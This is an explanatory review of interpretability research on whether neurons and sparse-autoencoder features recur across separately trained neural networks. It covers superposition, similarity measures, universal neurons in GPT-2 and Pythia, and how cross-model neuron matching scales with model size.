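# Do Sparse Features Recur Across Training Runs More Than Neurons Do?

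## Neurons, features and training runs

Whether two copies of a neural network trained from different random weights develop the same internal parts seems to depend on what counts as a part. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared the neurons of two such small language models, as well as the features they extracted from each with a sparse autoencoder. The median correlation between a part of one model and its closest counterpart in the other was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons.

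The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by studying its internal parts. Researchers do much of this work by hand, so it matters whether a finding about one network carries over to the next. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) argues that if separately trained networks form the same parts, researchers might one day draw up something like a periodic table of those parts to consult for every new model. If the details differ each time, close manual study makes less sense, and researchers would achieve more with automated methods.

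The degree to which separately trained networks form the same units or mechanisms is usually called universality. In a weaker sense, two networks can give the same outputs, or carry the same information in some layer, even if no individual component does the same job in both. The comparison of neurons with features uses a stronger sense, in which individual components must match across networks.

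### Neurons, features and superposition

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from that vector, the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. Part of each layer is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which computes

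$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}x + b_{\mathrm{in}}) + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector after rescaling, the $W$ and $b$ terms are weights and offsets that the network learns in training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one of the outputs of $\sigma$, and its value on a given token is its activation. The activation vector lists all of one layer's activations on one token. In the models of Bricken and colleagues, this vector has 512 entries. GPT-2 medium, one of the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has 98,304 neurons across its layers.

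Because $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, a neuron is more than an arbitrary coordinate. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors in which a language model stores its vocabulary. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix, and the inverse is built into the weights that read the embeddings, every coordinate changes but the model's output stays the same. There is therefore no reason to inspect one coordinate of an embedding rather than another, and the same is true of the residual stream. This change does not work in an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity would then act on different numbers. The paper therefore uses the word "neuron" only for layers with such a nonlinearity.

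A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. For example, a feature might be that the text is in Arabic script. When several features are present at once, the activation vector is approximately the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Researchers have not agreed on a much more precise definition. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that people can understand, but leaned towards defining it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Because that last definition already assumes recurrence, the looser definition above is safer for studying whether features recur.

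The distinction between neurons and features matters because a feature often does not have a neuron of its own. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. For example, one neuron in the language model studied by Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. This is possible because, although a space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Features stored this way interfere, because one active feature looks like faint activity in many others. Sparse features, which are each absent from most inputs, seldom interfere with one another.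 Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept only the two most important ones. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, though. Bricken and colleagues give the counterexample of a network with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next token. The average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$ if the neuron fires on one feature and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if it fires on two, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron even though no superposition is involved.

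### Sparse autoencoders

Suppose superposition is roughly right. Then the features exist as directions in activation space, but someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. It learns to rebuild the activation vectors of another model, which stays fixed, from a few active units out of a large set. For an activation vector $x$ of length $d$, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

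$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The first equation, the encoder, turns $x$ into a list $z$ of $n$ numbers, where $n$ is normally larger than $d$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on their 512 neurons. Each unit is called a latent. Many papers call it a feature, but a latent is an estimate of a feature, and the estimate can be bad. The second equation, the decoder, produces the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The latents and their decoder vectors together form the SAE's dictionary. Explained variance, a common measure of fit, is the share of the variance in the activations that $\hat{x}$ captures.

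Nothing so far forces $z$ to be sparse, and without sparsity the latents would have no particular reason to line up with features. Researchers enforce it in two main ways. The older way adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher has to tune. The penalty uses this sum instead of the number of active latents because a count provides no gradient for training. However, it also pushes every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. SAEs of this type usually also fix the decoder vectors at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

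Gao and colleagues used a different method, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

TopK removes the penalty and the shrinkage it causes, and lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly. In the reported tests, it also gave better reconstructions than the ReLU version at the same sparsity.

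An SAE is a fairly weak sparse coding method. Its encoder makes one pass, a matrix multiplication followed by ReLU or TopK, while stronger algorithms search step by step for the best sparse combination of features. Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE partly because it scales to billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself can't access, since an MLP layer also makes only one pass.

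### Two measures of similarity

To compare a unit in one network with a unit in another, researchers run both networks on the same text and record what each unit does. If $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the activations of two units over the same tokens, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $s$, their activation correlation is the Pearson correlation

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(v_i - \mu_i)(v_j - \mu_j)]}{s_i\, s_j}$$

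The correlation equals 1 when the two units rise and fall together exactly, even if their scales differ. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for neurons over 100 million tokens, and *Towards Universality* (2024) applied the same formula to the latents of two language models with different architectures. Units have no labels to show which ones correspond, so the common procedure takes each unit in the first network and finds its highest correlation with any unit in the corresponding set of the second. The figures of 0.72 and 0.46 are medians of these highest correlations. Their difference, 0.26, is a similarity gap, the amount by which matched features of two separately trained models agree better than matched neurons.

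Latents offer a second measure, because each has a decoder vector. The decoder cosine of two latents is the cosine of the angle between those vectors,

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

Computing the cosine between two latents' decoder vectors requires no text and little compute. The result is meaningful only if both vectors lie in the same activation space, and two separately trained models have separate spaces. For example, if we reorder the neurons in a three-neuron layer and move each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the model still computes exactly the same function. But a latent whose decoder vector was (1, 0, 0) under the old order may have (0, 0, 1) under the new one. The cosine between these vectors is 0, even though the latent fires on the same tokens and the activation correlation is 1.

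Two real training runs differ by more than a reordering, and models of different sizes also have vectors with different numbers of dimensions. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70m and 768 in Pythia-160m. To compare models despite these differences, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, first pair latents by activation correlation. They then test whether the decoder vectors stand in similar relations to one another in the two models, using measures that are unaffected by rotation. These measures compare the arrangement of the whole set, so a high score does not show that any single decoder vector has a counterpart in the other model.

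### Two things that "run" can mean

In papers on this subject, "across runs" or "across seeds" (a seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights) can refer to two different experiments. In a new model run, researchers retrain the network under study. Gurnee and colleagues did this with GPT-2 models from five seeds, reasoning that changing the seed is the smallest possible change and so gives a rough upper bound on the similarity to expect after larger changes. In a new autoencoder run, researchers keep the network fixed and retrain only the SAE on its activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the model, the data and the data order fixed and changed only the SAE's seed.

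| | New model run | New autoencoder run |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the network's weights, and with them its activation space | the SAE's weights only |
| Neurons | differ | stay the same |
| Latents | differ because the activations differ and because the SAE fit can differ | differ only because the SAE fit can differ |
| Direct measures | activation correlation | activation correlation, decoder cosine |

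A model's neurons are fixed once training ends, so two researchers who open the same file find the same neurons. SAE latents have to be fitted, and the result can depend on the SAE's starting weights because, as Paulo and Belrose note, its loss has many local optima. The effect can be large. In an SAE on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents recurred under a new seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how likely each latent was to reappear and found that latents differ.

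This complicates any comparison between models. When a latent from model A has no good match in model B, the models may represent different things, or their SAEs may have divided the same thing up differently. Bricken and colleagues mention both possibilities for their poorly matched features. Their comparison varied both the transformer and the SAE, and the two SAEs were also trained on activations from different tokens. The variation between SAEs might be expected to put features at a disadvantage against neurons, which makes it more surprising that features matched better.

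### Four features in two neurons

How could features match when neurons do not? Superposition offers a simple mechanism, and a case small enough to work by hand shows it. Take four independent features, $z_1$ to $z_4$, each with variance 1. Two models represent all four, but each model has only two neurons, and the models group the features differently:

- Model A: $a_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $a_2 = z_3 + z_4$
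- Model B: $b_1 = z_1 + z_3$ and $b_2 = z_2 + z_4$

Each neuron has variance 2. Neurons $a_1$ and $b_1$ share only $z_1$, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is $1/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}) = 0.50$. Each A neuron shares exactly one feature with each B neuron, so every other pair also has a correlation of 0.50, and no choice of partners gives a higher one.

One-to-one matching may be too strict. Linear regression can test whether the B neurons jointly contain what $a_1$ contains. The best prediction of $a_1$ from both B neurons is $\tfrac{1}{2}(b_1 + b_2)$, which is half the sum of all four features. The remaining error has variance 1, compared with 2 for $a_1$, so $R^2$, the share of variance that the regression explains, is 0.50. Both methods make the neurons look half alike, even though the two models have the same four features.

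Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show more generally, in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between two neurons depends only on the overlap between their mixing weights, which record how much of each feature goes into each neuron. For example, a neuron that carries only one feature has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with a neuron that mixes that feature equally with two others. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derive corresponding formulas for regression and for centered kernel alignment, a popular score that compares which inputs two networks treat as similar. The formula for centered kernel alignment also gives 0.50 for the four-feature example.

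Model A has two neurons for four features, so infinitely many combinations of $z_1$ to $z_4$ produce the same two activations. The features can be recovered from the neurons only if the features are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero most of the time.

Sparsity is necessary but not sufficient. In the example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ push model A's activation vector in the same direction, so even when only one of them is active, the activations don't show which. Changing the signs fixes this. Suppose model A's neurons are $z_1 - z_2$ and $z_3 - z_4$, model B's are $z_1 - z_3$ and $z_2 - z_4$, and the features are never negative. (The neurons must now be able to take negative values, so they can't be ReLU outputs.) Every pair of neurons still correlates at 0.50 in absolute value, and $R^2$ is still 0.50. But if only one feature is active at a time, the activations now identify it. In model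 A, for example, the first neuron is positive when $z_1$ is active and negative when $z_2$ is. An SAE with four latents could recover the features with ReLU alone, and its latents would correlate at 1.0 across the two models. This fails when independent features happen to be active together. If each feature is active on 1% of tokens, $z_1$ coincides with $z_2$ or $z_3$ on about 2% of the tokens where it is active, and on those tokens one model or the other gives a wrong value.

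The general theory is compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. It requires, as Liu and colleagues state, that at most $k$ of the $n$ features are active at once, with $k$ much smaller than $n$, and that the mixing approximately preserves the distances between sparse vectors. Random mixing meets the second condition with high probability if the number of neurons is of the order of $k\ln(n/k)$. Below roughly that level, the standard L1 recovery method fails abruptly, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes. For 4,096 features with 10 active at a time, the expression comes to about 60, so a layer of 512 neurons would be more than enough, at least if the constant in front is modest and the mixing behaves like random mixing. Longon and colleagues show that, under a strict form of these conditions and with an exact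 recovery method, the recovered features of the two networks match perfectly. An SAE is not an exact method, so its latents can match imperfectly even when the networks' features are identical.

When the conditions fail, Liu and colleagues count the shortfall as a real difference between the networks, because one network separates what the other merges. By that standard, the two models in the first version of the example, which has plus signs throughout, do differ. Model A cannot separate $z_1$ from $z_2$, but model B can if the features are sparse.

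## How well single neurons match between networks, 2015 to 2026

Researchers were comparing neurons across separately trained networks years before they had sparse autoencoder features to compare. Their results range from near-perfect matches to almost no similarity, partly because the networks differed and partly because each study defined a match in its own way.

### Image networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights. Each copy followed the AlexNet design, with five convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones. The copies were almost equally accurate, labelling between 58.65% and 58.84% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. A unit in a convolutional layer is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image. Li and colleagues ran the copies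 on the same images and correlated the activations of every unit in one copy with those of every unit in the same layer of another.

They then paired the units in two ways. The lenient method, which produced the medians of 0.72 and 0.46, finds each unit's best match and lets several units share a partner. The strict method allows each unit only one partner and picks the assignment with the highest total correlation. Both methods chose the same partner for most units. Where the methods disagreed, the strict partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest this can happen when, for example, one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, which leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner.

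Even with lenient pairing, many units had no good match:

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no match above 0.5 | Error when predicting one network from the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 |

In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. In layer 4, only 8% of units had a decent match, even though there were four times as many candidates as in the first layer, which should have made a match by luck more likely. Because correlation can miss some kinds of dependence, Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's value reduces uncertainty about another's. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

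The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, which tested whether a unit with no single counterpart might still be a combination of a few units in the other network. Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each unit from all the units in the same layer of the other network, then added an L1 penalty on the map's weights to see how few units were enough. In layer 1, an average of 4.7 units per prediction gave an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In layer 2, an average of 2.5 units gave 0.392, compared with 0.372. Li and colleagues concluded that small groups of units span the same low-dimensional subspaces in both networks, although the individual units within a group differ. In one case, four units in one network and three in the other all responded to green objects.

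This account works less well for the deeper layers. The heaviest penalty, which should push nearly all the map's weights to zero, gave errors of about 0.48 to 0.52 in every layer, so the unrestricted map's error of 0.478 in layer 4 means it predicted almost nothing. But a light penalty reduced the error in all five layers (to 0.423 in layer 4), which suggests the unrestricted maps weren't the best available. Li and colleagues did not know why the deeper maps did so badly and drew no strong conclusion from them.

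Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned the idea of matching groups into a formal definition. Write $z_v$ for the list of neuron $v$'s activations over all test inputs. A group $X$ from one network matches a group $Y$ from the other, at tolerance $\epsilon$, if a linear combination of the neurons in $Y$ comes close to every neuron in $X$,

$$\mathrm{dist}(z_x, \mathrm{span}(z_Y)) \le \epsilon\,\lVert z_x\rVert \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

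and the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. Two matches together always form another match, so there is a single largest one, $(X^*, Y^*)$. To find it, the algorithm starts with both layers complete and keeps deleting neurons that fail the test until none do. The similarity score is the share of neurons that survive.

Wang and colleagues applied this to VGG and ResNet image classifiers, with five differently initialised networks in each experiment. Most convolutional layers scored very low, and in deep networks the score was almost zero. Layers near the input and the output sometimes scored higher. They attributed this to the networks' shared input images and output labels, because even in those layers they found hardly any small groups that matched.

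This test is much stricter than the one that found near-perfect pairs in 2015, so the results don't necessarily conflict. For a single pair of neurons, $\epsilon$ limits the sine of the angle between their activation vectors, so a tolerance of 0.5 requires a cosine of at least 0.87, and anything lower doesn't count as a match. In the earlier example of four features in two neurons, the best regression leaves half of each neuron's variance unexplained, which is a relative distance of $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. At any tolerance below that, the algorithm would delete all four neurons and give a similarity of zero for two models with the same features. Wang and colleagues left open whether their networks had learned different representations or subspace matching was the wrong measure. Their result does show that close linear agreement is rare in the middle of these networks, even between groups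 of neurons.

### Why whole-layer scores can be high when neurons do not match

Other researchers compare two layers with a single number and often report high similarity. Two popular measures are singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). SVCCA keeps the directions along which each layer varies most, then finds linear combinations of them that correlate across the two networks. CKA compares which inputs produce similar activations in each network. Rotating one network's activation space changes neither score, because a rotation preserves the lengths and angles of the activation vectors. But a rotation can leave every neuron without a close match. Suppose a layer has 512 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and a second layer is a rotated copy in which every neuron mixes the original 512 with weights of equal size. Each neuron in one layer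 then correlates with each neuron in the other at only $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.04$ in absolute value, while both similarity scores are at their maximum.

Ignoring rotations makes sense because, as with word embeddings, the weights that read the activations can undo them. Wang and colleagues compare subspaces for the same reason. If two groups of neurons span the same subspace, the next layer can get the same information from either. Their score is therefore also unchanged by a rotation of the whole layer. It comes out lower than SVCCA or CKA because it counts only neurons that pass a strict test, while the other two include partial agreement. A high CKA score is good evidence that two layers carry similar information, but it doesn't show whether a particular neuron will reappear in the next training run.

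### From a universality claim to a test on GPT-2

Recurrence became a central issue in interpretability with *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah and colleagues. Gurnee and colleagues summarise its three speculative claims: features, understood as directions in activation space, are the basic unit for understanding a network; weights connect features into circuits; and similar features and circuits form across many different models. The third claim, universality, already had some support, since researchers had found detectors for curves and for boundaries between high and low spatial frequencies in several vision models. Later experiments on toy networks gave mixed results.

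The universality claim concerns features and circuits, so a failure to match neurons would not refute it. But neurons are easier to test, because researchers don't have to extract them first. Gurnee and colleagues also saw a practical use for the test, since a neuron that recurs in every model probably does something important and may be easier to understand than a typical neuron.

They used replications of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, with five models of each size trained from different seeds, along with Pythia-160M, a small model from a separate family. For each neuron in a model, they computed its activation correlation with every neuron in each of the other models over 100 million tokens. Unlike Li and colleagues, they searched all layers. For GPT-2 medium, this gave each neuron 98,304 candidates in each other model, and a search that wide could find a fairly high correlation even between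 largely unrelated neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed a baseline by multiplying the activations in each layer of the second model by a random Gaussian matrix, which is approximately a rotation, and searching again for the best match among the resulting coordinates. The rotated layer carries the same information, but its coordinates are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. If neurons were no more special than any other direction, the search would find matches about as good in the rotated layer as in the original.

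The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the amount by which the real neurons do better, averaged over the other models $M$:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_{j}\,\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} - \max_{j}\,\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{a,m}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a rotated coordinate. If a neuron's best match averages 0.75 in the real layers and 0.30 in the rotated ones, its excess correlation is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so this neuron would not qualify.

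| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% (the paper prints 1.23%) |

By this standard, at least 95% of the neurons in each model are not universal. Neurons that match in one other model tend to match in all of them. Each neuron in GPT-2 medium has a best correlation with a neuron in each of the other four models. The highest of these four correlations exceeded the lowest by only 0.049 on average, and by 0.105 for universal neurons. A neuron's best match also tended to be at a similar depth, which fits the idea that neurons at different depths do different jobs.

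Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal, and the share that qualifies depends heavily on the threshold chosen. A later study of GPT-2 small, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), tested three thresholds on the same models. At the latest checkpoint, 11.33% of neurons passed at 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6, so each step of 0.1 roughly halved the share. The share at 0.5 is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found, perhaps because Nandan and colleagues required a match in only one other model at a time and then averaged the shares.

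These shares are not directly comparable with those in the AlexNet table, so they don't show that language models are far less consistent than image models. In AlexNet's first layer, 83% of units had a match above 0.5, but that was a raw correlation with nothing subtracted. The AlexNet layers were also much narrower, and the first layer of an image network detects a fairly limited range of features, mostly edges and patches of colour.

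Model size can't fully explain why the share of universal neurons varies among these language models. GPT-2 small has more than three times the share of GPT-2 medium, so Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universality may fall as models grow. But Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, and its share is as low as GPT-2 medium's. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M also differ in their training text, how they encode word position and their use of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. GPT-2 small also has more neurons with nearly the same weights as another neuron in the same model. The experiments don't separate these possible causes.

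### What the universal neurons have in common

Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer. This suggests that universal neurons are useful, since weight decay penalizes large weights. They also have strongly negative input offsets, so they are inactive most of the time.

Universal and non-universal neurons differ most clearly in the values that go into the nonlinearity. For most non-universal neurons, these values are roughly normally distributed, with a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3 (kurtosis measures how much of a distribution lies in its extremes). Universal neurons have much higher skew and kurtosis. Their input is usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect from a neuron that responds to one specific thing in the text.

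Part of this contrast could come from how the score works. A rotated coordinate mixes thousands of neurons, so it mostly reflects broad patterns of activity across the layer. A neuron that is active on much of the text may follow those patterns and get a high baseline, while a rarely active neuron gets a low one. Subtracting the baseline would then favour sparse neurons somewhat, even if dense ones matched equally well. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because many of the universal neurons have simple descriptions.

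To find those descriptions, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test is a yes-or-no label on every token, such as whether the token contains a digit. The score is the share of a neuron's variance that disappears once the label is known:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

where $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is the label, $\sigma^2$ is variance and $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens with the label. A score of 1 means that the label accounts for everything the neuron does.

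The most common family consists of unigram neurons, which respond to one particular token (a word or part of a word) and are mostly in the first two layers. One subclass responds to single letters and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with them; 18 of the 26 English letters have a universal neuron of this kind. Other neurons respond to the previous token (for example, if it contains a comma), or to the position in the text regardless of the words. Some respond to grammatical features, such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and others to a subject, such as medicine, or a region, such as Canada, Japan or Latin America. The automatic tests worked less well for topics, so the list is incomplete.

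Many of these neurons have near-duplicates within the same model. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. The 1,253 universal neurons of GPT-2 medium therefore have considerably fewer than 1,253 distinct functions. But the duplicates rarely have identical weights. They may respond to the same common feature but differ in their responses to rarer ones, or their errors may differ, so that the model can average them out.

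Gurnee and colleagues also looked at output weights, which determine how a neuron affects the model's prediction. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a recognisable set of tokens. One raises the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Another lowers the probability of tokens that contain an opening bracket. Oddly, the suppressing neurons are more active when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and correct the model's confidence.

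The distribution of these roles recurs more reliably than the individual neurons do. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that promote a set of tokens become more common from about halfway through the network, and suppressing neurons abruptly come to outnumber them near the end. Five Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern. Li and colleagues had noticed something similar in AlexNet, where the average activity of the units in a layer followed almost the same distribution in every copy, but the most active filters in the first layer differed. The most active edge detector was horizontal in two copies and vertical in the other two.

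### Universal neurons during training

Nandan and colleagues used saved checkpoints of the five GPT-2 small models to study when universal neurons appear. They computed excess correlation over 5 million tokens at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, or 25%, 50% and 75% of training. The share of universal neurons was 4.74%, 5.56% and 5.71%, respectively, which they describe as early emergence followed by steady growth. But most of the growth happened in the first 100,000 steps, before the first checkpoint they examined, so the study doesn't show how it unfolded.

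More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was consistently above 90% in the last two of the twelve layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. If neurons crossed the threshold at random, only about 5% or 6% would still be universal, so the scores must reflect something stable. Some of the neurons that stopped being universal may have had scores close to 0.5 that barely changed.

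Nandan and colleagues then tested how much the model's predictions depend on universal neurons. They set neurons' outputs to zero and measured the rise in prediction loss and the KL divergence, a measure of how far the predicted next-token probabilities moved. Removing universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing non-universal neurons changed them very little. Universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect.

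The control in this comparison is unclear. The text describes it as removing all non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the neurons in the model. A language model is unlikely to lose that many with minimal damage, so the control was probably a smaller sample, but the paper doesn't give its size. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, and removing neurons with large weights should do more damage whether or not they recur in other networks. A fairer control would remove the same number of non-universal neurons with similar weights from the same layers. Without one, the experiment shows that universal neurons are important to the model, but not that they matter more than non-universal neurons with similar weights.

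### Matches between different kinds of model

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, went beyond changing the seed and looked for matching units across eight vision models with different designs and purposes. Five of them analyse images and were trained on class labels, captions or the images alone. The other three generate images. If a unit recurs in all eight, the cause is probably something in the visual world rather than a quirk of one training method.

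Each generator produced 1,600 images, which the image-analysis models then processed. The search algorithm resized the activation maps to a common grid and correlated every unit of the generator with every unit of each other model, across images and positions. It kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. A generator unit counted as a match across several models only if it had a partner in every one of them. Finally, the algorithm merged generator units that did the same thing.

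About 50 shared concepts typically remained for a given dataset. They included objects or parts of objects, such as a person's head, a hand or a fish, and visual properties such as contours, shading and the colour red. *Rosetta Neurons* shows that very different models have matching units, but it does not report what share of all units match.

The matched units were also useful for editing images. For example, lowering a single unit's activation and then searching for a generator input that produced the new activations could remove the beer from a glass. Matched units from all the image-analysis models also helped a generator reconstruct real photographs, raising the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, from 13.99 to 15.42. The baseline used no guidance, so any extra information about layout might have produced some of the gain.

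Even when units in two models are correlated, the obvious label for what they share can be wrong. The obvious label for one matched pair was "tongue", but in a picture of a dog with its mouth closed, both units responded at the place where the tongue would normally be.

The question of how common such neurons are went unanswered until Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) published *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They compared language models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5), with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and did the same kind of comparison on vision models of up to 5 billion parameters. In each comparison, they took two models of about the same size from different families and kept the pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. For language, they used about 10 million tokens.

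The number of matched neurons, $|\mathcal{R}|$, followed a power law in the number of neurons, $x$:

$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

An exponent below 1 means that larger models have more matched neurons, but that these make up a smaller share of the total. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of matches would grow about tenfold over that range, and their share would fall to about a fifth of its initial value. The same range of exponents fitted the vision models. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no trend with size, so having more neurons to choose from doesn't by itself explain the growth.

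This agrees with the suggestion of Gurnee and colleagues that the universal share falls in larger models, but the two counts are not comparable. Dravid and colleagues set no minimum correlation in their main analysis, so a weakly correlated pair qualifies as long as neither neuron has a better partner. This makes their criterion looser in that respect than an excess correlation of 0.5, but it is stricter about duplicates. If one model has four neurons for a word and the other has one, at most one of the four can form a pair. Larger models might have more duplicates, which would make the matched share fall faster than the share of neurons whose function recurs. The different criteria may also explain why the absolute numbers disagree. Gurnee and colleagues counted about 1,530 universal neurons in GPT-2 small and 1,253 in GPT-2 medium, whereas Dravid and colleagues found that the number of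 matched neurons grew throughout.

To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues treat neurons as a limited resource. They assume that networks remain in superposition as they grow, and that a neuron recurs only if a single feature dominates it. (Whether superposition really explains poor matching needs separate tests.) They rank the features by importance, with the feature of rank $r$ worth $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta > 1$. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly one neuron isolates that feature. The network then has to solve

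$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a badly isolated feature helps more than polishing one that is already clean. At the optimum, one more unit of isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, so $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is constant across those features. This gives

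$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0$$

and zero for features beyond the cutoff rank $r_0$. Adding up these values uses a budget that grows as $r_0^{\beta}$. Since the budget is proportional to $N$, the cutoff grows only as $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features clean enough to produce a match. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 would correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

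Because $\beta$ can take any value above 1, the model can fit any exponent between 0 and 1, so the fit alone is weak evidence for it. A more testable prediction is that as a network grows, the average isolation of its matched neurons should increase, while that of the rest should fall towards zero. Dravid and colleagues found signs of this in both kinds of network. In Pythia, the output weights of matched neurons became more concentrated on a few tokens as model size increased, and those of other neurons did not. For the vision model OpenCLIP, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked if the neuron responded to one coherent thing. The share of "yes" answers rose with model size for matched neurons and fell for the others. Both measures are indirect, and they advise reading them as trends across a population.

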